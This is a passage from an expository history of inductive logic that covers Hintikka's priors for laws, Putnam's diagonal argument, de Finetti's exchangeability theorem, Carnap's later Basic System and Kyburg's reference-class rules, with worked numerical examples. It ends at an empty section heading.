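By Bayes' theorem, the law now has a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/2 × 1/11) = 11/12. This falls to 0 if a single white ball appears, as it should. Hintikka's method, with priors of 1/3 for each of the three constituents, also gives 11/12, since the first black ball eliminates "nothing is black" and the other two have equal priors.

The law also affects predictions. After ten black balls, c* gives a probability of 11/12 that the next ball is black. In the simplified case the probability is 11/12 × 1 + 1/12 × 11/12 = 143/144, because the law is probably true and, if true, guarantees a black ball. Carnap had concluded that predictions do not need laws, but in Hintikka's system a person with good reason to believe a law can predict more confidently than one who only counts instances.

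Hintikka had to give up the assumption that Carnap shared with Johnson, because in Hintikka's system the probability of a kind also depends on how many different kinds have been observed. This is a minor loss, since a reasonable person might want the variety of the sample to count.

The repair depends entirely on the initial weight. In this example, n favourable cases multiply the odds on the law by n + 1.

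| Prior of the law | After 10 black balls | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1/100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hintikka controlled these weights with a second parameter, α, alongside Carnap's λ. When α is 0, all constituents have the same prior. As α grows, laws that leave more kinds empty get lower priors, and an infinite α gives Carnap's continuum, in which such laws have zero probability. Like λ, α reflects how orderly the user takes the world to be, and logic does not fix the value of either.

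Giving constituents equal priors makes a hypothesis's prior depend on the language. If "large" is added to "black", there are four basic kinds and fifteen possible combinations of them, excluding the empty one. Only three of the fifteen contain nothing but black things, so adding a predicate for size lowers the prior of "everything is black" from 1/3 to 1/5. The prior also depends on which predicate is basic. If it is Goodman's S instead of "black", the hypothesis that every marble is S starts with 1/3.

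Giving a law zero probability, as c* does for an endless urn, is not cautious, and it is no more neutral than giving it one of Hintikka's fractions. Someone who uses c* is certain, before drawing any balls, that the urn contains at least one white ball, and no run of black ones can make her doubt it. Hintikka answered part of the objection to Carnap's programme by showing that an inductive logic can let people learn laws from experience, but he could not show how quickly they ought to learn them.

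### Putnam's sequence

In a 1963 essay, later reprinted in his *Mathematics, Matter and Method* (1979), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam set out to prove that no definition of degree of confirmation can be adequate, or can match a reasonably good human judge who does without one. He considered individuals in a fixed order, like successive draws, and made two demands of the measure. First, if the colours follow any rule that a computer could follow, the measure should eventually give the correct next colour a probability above 1/2 and keep it there. Second, the measure's own values should be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it as a method.

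No measure can meet both demands. For any computable measure, we can construct an endless sequence of black and white balls as follows. Before each ball, we use the measure to calculate the probability that it will be black, given the colours so far. If the probability is above 1/2, the ball is white, and otherwise it is black. A computer could produce this sequence, because the measure is computable and each probability only has to be compared with 1/2. But the measure never gives the actual next colour a probability above 1/2, so someone using it would never learn the rule.

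For c* with one predicate, the construction gives a very simple result.

| Draw | Probability of black before the draw | Colour chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Black |
| 2 | 2/3 | White |
| 3 | 1/2 | Black |
| 4 | 3/5 | White |
| 5 | 1/2 | Black |
| 6 | 4/7 | White |

If the colours of the drawn balls alternate, a person would notice after a dozen draws. But c* does not depend on the order of the draws, so even after a million it would still give each colour about an even chance of coming next. A measure that detects alternation is easy to design, but Putnam's construction would then produce a more complicated, still computable sequence that the new measure fails to predict.

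Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume any order among individuals, so the argument did not apply to them. For languages with an order, he would consider only what he called laws of finite span, in which the colour of each ball depends on a fixed number of balls just before it. This restriction allows a law of alternating colours, since each colour depends on the previous one, but excludes Putnam's example, that the balls in prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap said that no physicist would take a law like Putnam's seriously. Putnam insisted that scientists could establish it if it were true, so a reconstruction of their methods must also be able to establish it.

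The first half of Carnap's reply concedes too much. Sterkenburg (2018) argues in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam's impossibility claim stands. Sterkenburg also observes that Carnap had recognised the need to take order into account, and should have agreed that a method is too weak if it cannot learn that position matters. The restriction to finite span is a better defence. A computer can list all the laws of finite span, and a measure that gives each of them some positive weight will learn whichever is true. This removes the contradiction, but only because the user assumes in advance that nature follows no other kind of law. Carnap had hoped to replace such assumptions about the world with definitions.

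Putnam thought his argument revealed a weakness peculiar to probability measures. Scientists invent hypotheses, he said, and a sensible method is to keep a list of those people have proposed and predict with the first one that fits the data. If the true rule is ever on the list, this method will eventually settle on it. Carnap was willing to grant that acceptance might depend on which hypotheses people propose.

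The comparison is unfair, as Sterkenburg argues, building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour. No computer can list all computable rules and nothing else, so a list of such rules that is certain to contain the true one must come from a source that is not computable. Putnam relied on such a source by treating the invention of hypotheses as something outside the method. Someone using probabilities can take the same list, give each hypothesis on it a positive prior, and also converge on the true one. Without that source, each method fails on some computable sequence. Putnam's argument therefore shows that no method of learning is universal, which is a broader conclusion than he wanted, and it gives no reason to prefer other methods to Carnap's.

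Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, had meanwhile been looking for such a universal method. He took the problem from Carnap and used Carnap's notation for the degree of confirmation that a certain symbol will come next in a long sequence. One of his proposals of 1964 was a mixture of all computable probability measures, each with a positive weight. Suppose that the true rule has a weight of 1/1,000. The mixture then gives any opening stretch of the true sequence, however long, a probability of at least 1/1,000. Each time the mixture gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability of the whole stretch is at least halved. Ten halvings would take it below 1/1,000, so this can happen at most nine times.

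Putnam's construction does not apply to the mixture, but only because no computer can calculate the mixture. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) examines a later version, due to Leonid Levin, whose values for whole sequences a computer can approach step by step from below. The gain is small, because predictions for the next symbol are ratios of these values, and a computer cannot approach the ratios even in that way. There are also infinitely many versions, depending on which universal computer one uses to encode the rules, and two versions can assign very different values to any given sequence. The values therefore depend on the choice of computer, much as Carnap's depended on the choice of predicates.

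Putnam also wanted the language of inductive logic to be rich enough for the whole of science. Carnap's systems, with their simple one-place predicates, fall far short of this, although he briefly suggested using arithmetic as a base in 1950. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that if one does so and gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1, as one would expect of a logical measure, then no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, and so no computer can calculate them. If a formula could, one could define the true statements of arithmetic within arithmetic as those with probability 1, which the logician Alfred Tarski proved impossible. They get definable probabilities from a weaker system that relies on what one can prove in arithmetic instead of what is true, but these are still not computable.

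### Lakatos's verdict

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher of science who worked with Popper in London, reviewed the dispute in "Changes in the Problem of Inductive Logic" (1968). He allowed that a research programme can progress by replacing its original problem with more interesting ones, but argued that Carnap's programme had done the opposite. It had set out to measure how well evidence supports scientific theories. When the theories' degree of confirmation turned out to be zero, the programme measured support for their next instances instead, and after that the discussion turned to rational betting. Lakatos called this a degenerating shift, in which people increasingly solved difficulties that the programme itself had created.

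Lakatos's best argument concerned language. A new theory often introduces new predicates and changes people's views about which ways of comparing things matter. If degrees of confirmation depend on the predicates, a change of theory can alter those degrees without any new observation, much as adding the word "large" to the language lowered the probability of another black ball, after three black ones, from 4/5 to 5/7. Lakatos thought that choosing a language already involves judging which theories are promising. Carnap, who regarded this choice as practical, could agree with most of the argument, but it leaves inductive logic with much less to settle than he had hoped in 1945.

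The complaint about predictions is less fair. Carnap introduced instance confirmation in the same paper as c*, before anyone had criticised the measure, and explained why he thought an engineer building a bridge needs nothing more. Hintikka had also restored positive probabilities to laws two years before Lakatos's essay appeared. Hintikka's approach required another number that nobody could derive from logic, and Carnap was still working at the time on a system that would have several such numbers.

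## 1955–1980: Carnap's later view and de Finetti's theorem

Carnap could not derive λ from logic, but in the subjective theory it measures how firmly a person holds an opinion about an unknown frequency before she sees any evidence. This interpretation rests on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who had independently reached Ramsey's result about bets. He published the theorem in French in 1937, and an English translation, *Foresight*, followed in 1964.

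### A coin of unknown bias

People often say that a bent coin has some unknown probability of landing heads. This is an odd thing to say if probability is a person's degree of belief, because the coin has no beliefs and the speaker is not asking about her own. De Finetti looked for a condition on her beliefs that could replace the unknown probability, and he called it exchangeability. The tosses are exchangeable for her if she gives the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of heads and the same number of tails. For example, heads, heads, tails is as probable for her as tails, heads, heads.

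Suppose she thinks the coin came from a box in which half the coins land heads 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent. Her probability for two heads is the average of 0.64 and 0.04, which is 0.34. Her probability for a head and then a tail is 0.16, the same as for a tail and then a head. The tosses are therefore exchangeable for her, but not independent. Her probability for heads on the second toss is 0.5 at the start, and rises to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68 if the first toss lands heads.

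In this example, exchangeability follows from an opinion about two sorts of coin. De Finetti proved the converse. If a person treats an unlimited sequence of trials as exchangeable, then there is exactly one distribution μ (mu) of weights over the numbers p from 0 to 1 for which

P(r successes in n trials, in a given order) = ∫ p^r (1 − p)^(n − r) dμ(p).

The expression p^r (1 − p)^(n − r) is the probability of that order if every trial succeeds independently with the same probability p. The integral averages this expression over all values of p, weighted by μ. The person's beliefs have the same form as if she had been thinking about boxes of biased coins, though she may never have done so.

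The proof uses the direct inference that Carnap derived from symmetry. Suppose K of a very long run of N tosses land heads, and she has some probability for each value of K. Given K, exchangeability makes every arrangement equally probable, so the first n tosses are like n draws, without replacement, from an urn that holds K tickets marked "heads" and N − K marked "tails". If N is much larger than n, removing n tickets hardly changes the proportions in the urn, so a given order with r heads has a probability of almost (K/N)^r (1 − K/N)^(n − r). Her overall probability for that order is the average of these values, weighted by her probabilities for K. As N grows without limit, K/N becomes p and the weights become μ. So μ is her opinion about the share of heads in the very long run, and she must be certain that this share will approach some limit, whereas Reichenbach had only been able to say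 what to do if a limit exists.

The sequence has to be unlimited. Someone who draws both balls from an urn that holds one black ball and one white ball gives each of the two possible orders a probability of 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no average over constant frequencies can give these values. Two blacks have a probability of 0, so the average would have to put all its weight on a frequency of 0 for black, which would make two whites certain.

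The theorem also explains when people learn from experience. The probability of one head is the average of p, and the probability of two heads is the average of p². The average of the squares is larger than the square of the average, unless all the weight is on one value of p. So after one head, a second head is more probable than the first was, except for a person who was already certain of the long-run frequency.

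### The opinions behind Carnap's measures

Exchangeability is the same condition as the symmetry that Carnap required of c. W. E. Johnson had also stated it in 1924 as the "permutation postulate". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap had read the passage and taken notes on it but forgotten it by the late 1940s. Because the conditions are the same, every symmetrical measure for an unlimited sequence of individuals has its own μ.

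For c* with two properties, μ is uniform, with the same weight on every frequency from 0 to 1. The integral for a given order of s1 black and s2 white balls is then

∫ p^s1 (1 − p)^s2 dp = (s1! × s2!) / (s + 1)!,

which is exactly the weight m* that Carnap obtained by dividing structure-descriptions equally. His count of logical cases and Laplace's assumption about an unknown proportion are one and the same measure. Equal weights for state-descriptions correspond to a μ that puts everything on p = 1/2, which is why a person who uses them cannot learn.

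The other values of λ correspond to what statisticians call beta priors. A beta prior with parameters a and b has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1). After s1 successes and s2 failures, Bayes' theorem multiplies this by p^s1 (1 − p)^s2, and the result is another beta distribution, with parameters a + s1 and b + s2. The average of p is now

(s1 + a) / (s + a + b).

When a and b both equal λ/2, this is Carnap's 1952 formula for two kinds. For more than two kinds, the corresponding prior is the Dirichlet, which has one parameter for each kind. The table shows the opinions about a coin that correspond to some values of λ.

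| λ | Prior probability that the long-run frequency of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 | Probability of heads after one head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| infinity | 1 | 0.50 |

A person would probably think even λ = 10 far too low for a coin from her own purse, while λ = 1 might suit a coin from a conjuror's pocket. On the subjective reading, we have no reason to expect one value of λ to be right for both coins.

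### Does the coin have a probability of its own?

De Finetti concluded that science can do without objective probability. In the 1974 preface to the English edition of his textbook, he wrote that probabilistic reasoning "merely stems from our being uncertain about something" (discussed in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*). He thought it made no difference whether the uncertainty concerned the future, a forgotten past, or the result of a calculation nobody had bothered to do.

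Donald Gillies, a British philosopher, sets out the difficulty for this view in *The subjective theory*. The probability that an atom of a particular uranium isotope will disintegrate within a year seems as objective as the isotope's mass, because physicists can calculate it from quantities in their textbooks. If the probability is only a person's degree of belief, subjectivists have to explain why everyone has the same one.

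De Finetti could explain the agreement by exchangeability and many observations. Suppose that one person uses λ = 2 for a coin and another uses λ = 10. After 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, their probabilities for another head are 0.7999 and 0.7997. They came to agree this closely by updating different opinions on the same tosses, without having to discover a property of the coin called its probability. Anyone else who treats the tosses as exchangeable, and did not rule out frequencies near 0.8 in advance, would also come close to agreeing with them after enough such tosses.

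A realist accepts the mathematics but holds that μ expresses uncertainty about something real, perhaps a frequency or a chance. She can ask why anyone would treat the tosses as exchangeable. The usual reasons are that the same coin is tossed in the same way and that no toss affects the next. If someone bends the coin after the fiftieth toss, a sensible person stops treating the earlier and later tosses as exchangeable, and the realist says this is because bending the coin changed its probability of heads. De Finetti can answer that bending changed the coin's shape, and that beliefs may depend on the shape without any further property in between. This answer is fair for coins but less convincing for uranium, because physicists do not explain an atom's decay by anything like a shape, and the decay rate itself is the property they assign to the atom.

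The equation is true whether p is a real feature of the coin or only a device for organising someone's beliefs, so the theorem does not decide between them. It does show that a person who rejects objective probabilities can make every calculation about exchangeable trials that a believer in them makes. Carnap could read p as a probability2 and μ as the degrees of confirmation of the different hypotheses about p. The probability of the next success is then the average of p, which he had called the best estimate of the frequency.

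### When the order matters

Huttegger (2016) explains in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* that Carnap and de Finetti disagreed about the basis for assuming exchangeability. In his early work, Carnap thought that reason requires this assumption of anyone who has no evidence that the order of observations matters. De Finetti considered it a personal judgement that requires some knowledge of the situation. He therefore justified rules such as Laplace's only relative to their assumptions. Someone who accepts the assumptions behind such a rule should use it, and someone who uses it while denying them is inconsistent, but nothing obliges anyone to accept them.

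De Finetti had the stronger argument. Exchangeability expresses a belief that the order doesn't matter, which is different from not knowing whether it does. For example, c* cannot learn to predict alternating colours. After black, white, black, white, black, white, it gives black a probability of 1/2. A person who suspects that each colour may depend on the one before could instead count how often each colour follows the other. Both times a ball followed a white one, it was black, so if she applies Laplace's rule to these two cases, the probability of black is (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4.

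Her beliefs satisfy a weaker condition called Markov exchangeability. She gives equal probability to any two sequences that start with the same colour and contain the same number of steps of each kind, such as black to white. A theorem like de Finetti's holds for such sequences too, with the frequencies of the different steps as the unknown quantities.

No evidence can lead a person from full exchangeability to the weaker condition. She can learn that order matters only if she allows for it from the start, in which case her beliefs were not exchangeable to begin with. If she starts with equal confidence in c* and in the method that counts steps, the six balls make the second method nearly six times as probable as c*, because it gives their exact order a probability of 1/24 and c* gives it 1/140.

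Trials can also be of different types, such as tosses of two different coins, or the results for men and women who are given a drug. A doctor may think that the order of the men's results doesn't matter, and nor does the order of the women's, but that swapping a man's result with a woman's could matter. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability and proved that it corresponds to a separate unknown frequency for each type. The doctor's prior can connect the two frequencies, so that good results among men make her more confident that the drug will help women.

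### Credence and credibility

While de Finetti's ideas were spreading in English, Carnap was changing his account of what probability1 is for. Sznajder attributes the change largely to John Kemeny, a mathematician who worked closely with him in the early 1950s and introduced him to the subjective theory. Carnap came to describe probability1 as the value a rational person should use to calculate the expected utility of an action, and he eventually stopped presenting his work as a theory of confirmation.

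This brought actual belief, which he had once left to psychologists, into inductive logic. He distinguished a person's credence at a given time from her more permanent credibility function, which specifies what her credence in any hypothesis would be if she began with no evidence and then acquired a given body of total evidence. Carnap gave an example in *Inductive Logic and Rational Decision* (1969). Two people each believe to degree 2/3 that the next ball from an urn will be white, but one has seen mostly white balls and the other mostly black, so only the first person's credence is reasonable. We can't judge whether either of them is rational from the number 2/3 alone. We have to look at how each of them passes from evidence to belief, which is what a credibility function describes.

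The distinction between credence and credibility allowed Carnap to concede a good deal to the subjectivists. Someone who has glimpsed the seventh ball in a row may be more confident that it is black than that the eighth is, so her credences are not symmetric. "A nonsymmetric credence function may still be rational," Carnap wrote. He added that de Finetti, Savage and his former student Richard Jeffrey were right to restrict symmetry to special cases if they meant credence, but he still required symmetry of credibility.

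Carnap imagined designing a robot that would make observations and act on them, and asked which credibility function it would be reasonable to build in. He was not describing the beliefs of actual people, so the function can assign beliefs to a state without evidence even though nobody has ever been in that state. French (2015) discusses this under the heading of "robot epistemology" in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*. The robot makes the idea clear, but a designer who knows what it will be used for will want to build that knowledge in, and one who knows nothing about its use has no obvious reason to prefer λ = 2 to λ = 10.

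Credibility does have one advantage over credence as a measure of support. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that if a scientist is already certain of some evidence e, her probability for a hypothesis given e is the same as her probability for the hypothesis, so e seems unable to support anything. Carnap's account avoids this problem by comparing the hypothesis's probability given e with its probability under a function that does not assume e. A black ball that everybody saw last week still supports the prediction that the next one will be black, because the prediction's probability under c* is 2/3 with that evidence and only 1/2 without it.

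Once Carnap had tied probability1 to decisions, others could restate his conditions without mentioning logical relations. In *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, Wakker (2013) derives Carnap's formula from conditions on a doctor's choices. One condition concerns a treatment that saves money only if the next patient has a particular disease. Each additional patient found to have the disease should make that treatment more attractive. Wakker notes that this condition is wrong for sampling without replacement, where each black ball drawn leaves fewer behind. A doctor who satisfies all the conditions chooses as if she were using Carnap's formula, whether she regards the probabilities as logical or as her own opinion.

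### The Basic System

Carnap's last account of inductive logic, "A Basic System of Inductive Logic", was edited by Jeffrey and came out in two parts, in 1971 and 1980, after Carnap's death in 1970. In it, Carnap assigned probabilities to propositions instead of sentences in a formal language, as he had done earlier. He also required all the properties in a family to be of one type, or "modality", such as colour or shape. Goodman's "grue" mixes colour with time, so it cannot belong to a family.

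Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, sets out the axioms for a single family. Besides the ordinary rules of probability, there are four:

- Regularity: every possible description of a finite sample has a probability above 0.
- Symmetry: permuting the individuals does not change the probability of such a description.
- Instantial relevance: learning that one individual has a property makes it more probable that another individual has it.
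- The λ-condition: the probability that the next individual has a property depends only on the size of the sample and the number of individuals in it that have the property.

Symmetry alone guarantees that a positive instance never lowers the probability of another, so the third axiom only excludes people who are certain of the frequency in advance. The fourth is Johnson's old assumption. If a family has at least three properties, the axioms imply that there are a positive number λ and, for each property i, a number γi (gamma) between 0 and 1, such that the next individual has property i with a probability of

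(si + λγi) / (s + λ).

Here γi is the probability of the property before any observation. In 1952 it was 1/k for each of the k properties, but now the values may differ as long as they add up to 1. In Maher's example, γ1 is 1/4 and λ is 2. Three individuals with different properties have been observed, and one of them has the first property. The probability that a fourth individual has the first property is (1 + 2 × 1/4)/(3 + 2) = 3/10. In de Finetti's terms, the formula comes from a Dirichlet prior with parameters λγ1, λγ2 and so on, and varying λ and the γ values gives every such prior.

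Carnap proposed to find γ geometrically. The possible colours form a space in which similar colours are close together, and red occupies a region of it. He drafted a section on the subject, *The Attribute Space; Distance and Widths of Attributes* (1968), and suggested that γ for red should be the region's share of the whole space. If red fills a twentieth of the space's volume, γ is 1/20.

This removes a defect of the earlier systems, in which dividing "not black" into white and red changed the probability of black. The region for black is the same size however one divides the rest, so if it fills half the space and λ is 2, the probability of black after three black balls is 4/5 in either case. But a region's share of the space depends on how one measures the space. For von Kries's substance, a specific volume below 1.5 has a γ of 1/4 on the scale of volumes and 1/2 on the scale of densities.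 Maher agrees that different representations give different values. He expects any natural representation to give a value close enough to our vague judgement of the initial probability. If one didn't, he would choose another that did, so the judgement would determine the geometry.

After working through various examples, Carnap concluded that λ should not be much less than 1 or much greater than 2, and that it should be 1 or 2 because whole numbers are simplest. Maher argues for 2. If γ is 1/2, he finds it natural to give every value of the unknown physical probability the same weight. This leads to Laplace's rule, which Carnap's formula matches only if λ is 2. However, the same reasoning about four properties of equal width, with the same weight for every possible combination of their four frequencies, leads to λ = 4. Maher's argument therefore works only if one has some reason to start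 with two properties.

Maher has a second reply to the charge that λ is arbitrary. Carnap called a function logical if its values follow from its definition without any appeal to facts, and they do so whatever number the definition contains. The reply is correct about Carnap's usage, but in this sense even a function that ignored all evidence would be logical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that definability is not enough, and that Carnap's measures should be called logical because, like deductive logic, they treat all individuals alike. That is a better reason, but it supports only the axiom of symmetry and does not determine λ or γ.

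### Similar properties

The λ-condition fails when some properties are more alike than others. If the first bird of an unknown species is orange, the next seems more likely to be red than if the first had been blue. But the λ-condition requires the probability of red to be the same in both cases, because each sample consists of one bird that is not red. Carnap knew about the problem and thought the condition appropriate only where such differences in similarity do not matter. For other cases he introduced further numbers, η (eta), which measure how similar two properties are, but he died before completing this part of the system.

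The American philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a repair that keeps exchangeability but gives up the λ-condition. A person divides her confidence among several of Carnap's methods instead of using one. Suppose she thinks that the species is either mostly warm-coloured or mostly blue, and considers the two equally likely. She represents the first possibility by γ values of 0.45 for red, 0.45 for orange and 0.10 for blue, and the second by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, with λ = 10 for both. Her initial probability for red is 0.25. Seeing an orange bird raises it to 0.37, mainly by making the first possibility more credible, while seeing a blue bird lowers it to 0.08. A single method with the same initial probabilities and the same λ would give 0.23 after either observation.

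In Skyrms's system, similarity matters less as evidence accumulates, because after thousands of birds every method on the list predicts with the observed frequencies. Huttegger thinks this is right for two coins that happen to look alike, but not always. In an example that Peter Achinstein had used against Carnap, osmium, platinum and rhodium share important chemical properties, which seems a lasting reason to treat tests of whether osmium and rhodium conduct electricity as relevant to platinum. Huttegger weakens partial exchangeability and derives a formula in which results of another type always count, at a fixed discount β (beta).

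Imagine a drug trial with three possible outcomes, and suppose that 2 of 4 women and 30 of 40 men have recovered. With one fictitious patient for each outcome and β = 0.1, each man counts as a tenth of a woman, and the probability that the next woman will recover is

(2 + 0.1 × 30 + 1) / (4 + 0.1 × 40 + 3) = 6/11, or about 0.55.

With the women's results alone it would be 3/7, or about 0.43. Borrowing from the men is reasonable when there are only four women, but harder to defend after a million. If equal numbers of both have taken the drug, and in the long run half of the women and three quarters of the men recover, the formula's prediction for women approaches 0.52. Huttegger accepts this and replies that if the types really depend on each other throughout, predictions should use the dependence. The doctor has to decide whether they do. Huttegger does not expect any single inductive logic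 to capture every kind of analogy.

### The dispute over Carnap's development

Skyrms, Sandy Zabell, Maria Carla Galavotti and John Earman have concluded that Carnap moved from a logical conception of probability to a subjective one. In *What Is Probability*, Sznajder names them as the defenders of what has become the common view, and argues against it.

Zabell, in *Carnap on Probability and Induction* (2024), holds that Carnap's views changed substantially after 1950 and that readers often underestimate how much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Zabell distinguishes a "Carnap1" from a "Carnap2" and sees Carnap's switch from sentences to events as a sign of the change. The Encyclopedia describes this as probably an exaggeration. The switch is weak evidence by itself, because the same calculations work for both sentences and events. Carnap's concessions about credence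 and the growing number of measures he considered acceptable are stronger evidence.

Carnap denied that he had changed his mind, maintaining in 1963 that nothing he had ever said made his concept of probability "subjectivistic". Sznajder (2018), in *Inductive Logic as Explication*, takes the denial seriously. She reads Carnap as building a framework of possible concepts, from which people could adopt those that served them, and never as trying to discover logical relations that exist independently of us. Most of the changes were in how he described the vague concept he wanted to replace, first as evidential support and later as a guide to decisions, rather than in the formal theory. On this reading, the early Carnap is no clearer a case of the logical interpretation than the late Carnap is of the subjective one. French also compares Carnap to an engineer looking for a design that is good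 enough, and quotes Carnap's 1966 remark that the purpose of inductive logic is "precisely to improve our guesses".

This fits what Carnap wrote about c*, which he had never presented as the only correct measure. But it puts him closer to the subjectivists, in 1950 as well as in 1970. If people adopt inductive methods to suit their purposes, logic alone cannot settle their disagreements, and Keynes had claimed more than that for logical probability. The late Carnap differs from de Finetti in believing that some consistent people still reason badly. If someone's credibility function favours the eighth ball over the seventh before there is any evidence about either, Carnap would call her irrational, while de Finetti would say only that she has an unusual opinion.

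Jeffrey went further than his teacher Carnap by accepting any consistent set of beliefs as a starting point. He also gave up the assumption that learning means becoming certain of a statement of evidence. Suppose a person using c* sees the first ball in bad light and comes to believe to degree 0.8 that it is black. The probability that the next ball is black is 2/3 if the first one was, and 1/3 if it was not. Jeffrey's rule averages these two probabilities, weighted by the person's new degrees of belief about the first ball, which gives 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

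A credibility function cannot give this answer directly, because she has no statement of what she saw to enter as her total evidence. Carnap had always denied that observation reports are beyond doubt, yet his method assigns probability 1 to any statement used as evidence, and Maher remarks that Carnap never explained how the two fit together. Maher himself proposes treating a report as certain only while an error in it would have no important consequences. The person at the urn might then enter "black" if a penny is at stake, but go back to look at the ball if her savings are at stake.

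## 1961–1994: Rules for basing belief on known frequencies and chances

Carnap and de Finetti could both derive a degree of belief about a single case from a known frequency because they assumed symmetry. Outside examples with urns, people usually know something that sets the individual case apart, and then symmetry no longer helps. From 1961 the American philosopher Henry Kyburg worked out rules for such cases, basing every probability on known frequencies. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), proposed starting from the chances of single events instead.

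### A patient with two survival rates

A woman of 75 has a tumour that was diagnosed early. Among patients over 70 with this kind of tumour, 40 per cent live for at least five more years. Among patients of all ages with an early diagnosis, 80 per cent do. She belongs to both groups and must choose which frequency to use to estimate her own chance of living that long. The reference class is the group whose frequency one applies to an individual, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing it the reference class problem.

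It would help to know the survival rate of patients who are over 70 and also had an early diagnosis. If nobody has studied these patients, the two known rates may not limit what their rate could be. For example, if each group has 1,000 members and 200 people belong to both, rates of 40 and 80 per cent are consistent with all 200 having lived or all 200 having died.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with stable statistics, but here neither group contains the other. Narrowing also has a limit, because the narrowest class to which the woman belongs contains only her, and its survival rate is 0 or 1. Loui (2013) makes the same point about a baseball game in *Computing Reference Classes*, which dates from 1986. Anyone who knew the percentage of victories among games identical to the next one would already know its result.

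### Kyburg's rules

In Kyburg's system, a probability is an interval, such as 0.38 to 0.42. According to *Knowledge and Uncertainty* (2013), one of his conference papers from the 1980s, the interval describes how strongly someone with a given body of knowledge ought to believe a statement. The relation between the statement and the knowledge is logical, as in Carnap's probability1, but the numbers come from frequencies.

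Unique events have probabilities too, because two statements get the same probability if we know that either both are true or both are false. Kyburg (2013), in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, a paper from the late 1980s, gives the example of someone who will choose chocolate ice cream if and only if a coin lands tails. Nobody has statistics about that particular choice, but the probability that the person chooses chocolate is the same as the probability of tails.

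To choose between classes, one compares their intervals:

- If neither interval contains the other, the two classes disagree. The narrower class wins if it lies within the other.
- If the classes disagree and neither lies within the other, one can use neither.
- If one interval contains the other, the classes agree, and one uses the shorter interval, even if it belongs to the wider class.

The table applies these rules to the patient, with intervals for her two groups in place of exact rates.

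| Rate for patients over 70 | Rate for early diagnoses | Rate for patients in both groups | Her probability of living five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38–0.42 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.55–0.75 |
| 0.38–0.42 | 0.78–0.82 | 0.30–0.90 | 0.30–0.90 |
| 0.38–0.42 | unknown | 0.30–0.90 | 0.38–0.42 |
| 0.38–0.42 | 0.78–0.82 | unknown | 0–1 |

In the first row, the rate for patients in both groups conflicts with the other two, and the doctor uses it because it belongs to the narrower class. In the second, the interval for patients in both groups is wide enough to contain the other two, perhaps because researchers have followed only a dozen such patients. The other two conflict with each other, so only the wide interval is left. In the third, nothing conflicts with the rate for patients over 70, so the doctor can use it. If she then learned the rate for early diagnoses, she would move from the third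 row to the second, and her answer would become much vaguer.

Using the shorter interval is often sensible. Suppose we know that 70 to 80 per cent of birds chirp, but almost nothing about how many magpies do. If we learn that Tweety is a magpie, we should still use what we know about birds. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* defends this judgement with a method that counts possible worlds, although the method disagrees with Kyburg's rule in other cases. The paper also criticizes theories of this type for usually giving no useful answer when several classes compete.

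The last row of the table is such a case. Kyburg discusses a man who is both a Quaker and a Republican, where 90 per cent of Quakers and 20 per cent of Republicans are pacifists. He thought it "not entirely unreasonable" that conflicting information should leave us in ignorance. An interval from 0 to 1 is an honest statement of that ignorance, but it doesn't help a patient who has to decide about treatment.

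Loui describes a way to combine the two rates by pairing every patient over 70 with every patient who had an early diagnosis, then discarding the pairs in which one lived and the other died. Both lived in 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of all the pairs, and both died in 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The proportion who lived among the remaining pairs is 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. As Loui says, this assumes a kind of independence. It also ignores the survival rate among all patients with this tumour. If that rate is 70 per cent over five years, and age and early diagnosis are independent both among those who live and among those who die, Bayes' theorem gives about 0.53 instead.

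Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (2013), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, another paper written earlier than its date suggests, concede that conflicts of this kind have been a problem for the system and propose a further rule. Kyburg (1983) concedes more broadly that, in applications of the 1974 version, it was hard to be sure that one had found the right reference class.

The probability also depends on how an individual is selected. Kyburg imagines a room with 100 balls, 50 of them black. Nine urns hold four black balls and one white ball each, and a tenth holds the other 14 black and 41 white balls. If someone picks one of the 100 balls at random, the probability of black is 0.5. If she picks an urn at random and then a ball from it, the probability is 9/10 × 4/5 + 1/10 × 14/55, or about 0.75. Kyburg treats this as a frequency among pairs of an urn and a ball, and gives it precedence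 when we know that she picked the ball in two stages. He uses Bayes' theorem in the same way, with known frequencies as the priors.

Kyburg also had to limit which collections count as classes. For example, our patient and 99 people known to have survived form a collection in which at least 99 per cent survive. This collection neither contains the class of patients over 70 nor lies within it, so if it counted as a class, the doctor could no longer use the rate for patients over 70. The collection is obviously artificial, like Goodman's predicate S, but we can't establish that from frequencies. Kyburg's system therefore also depends on a choice of language.

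### From frequencies to belief

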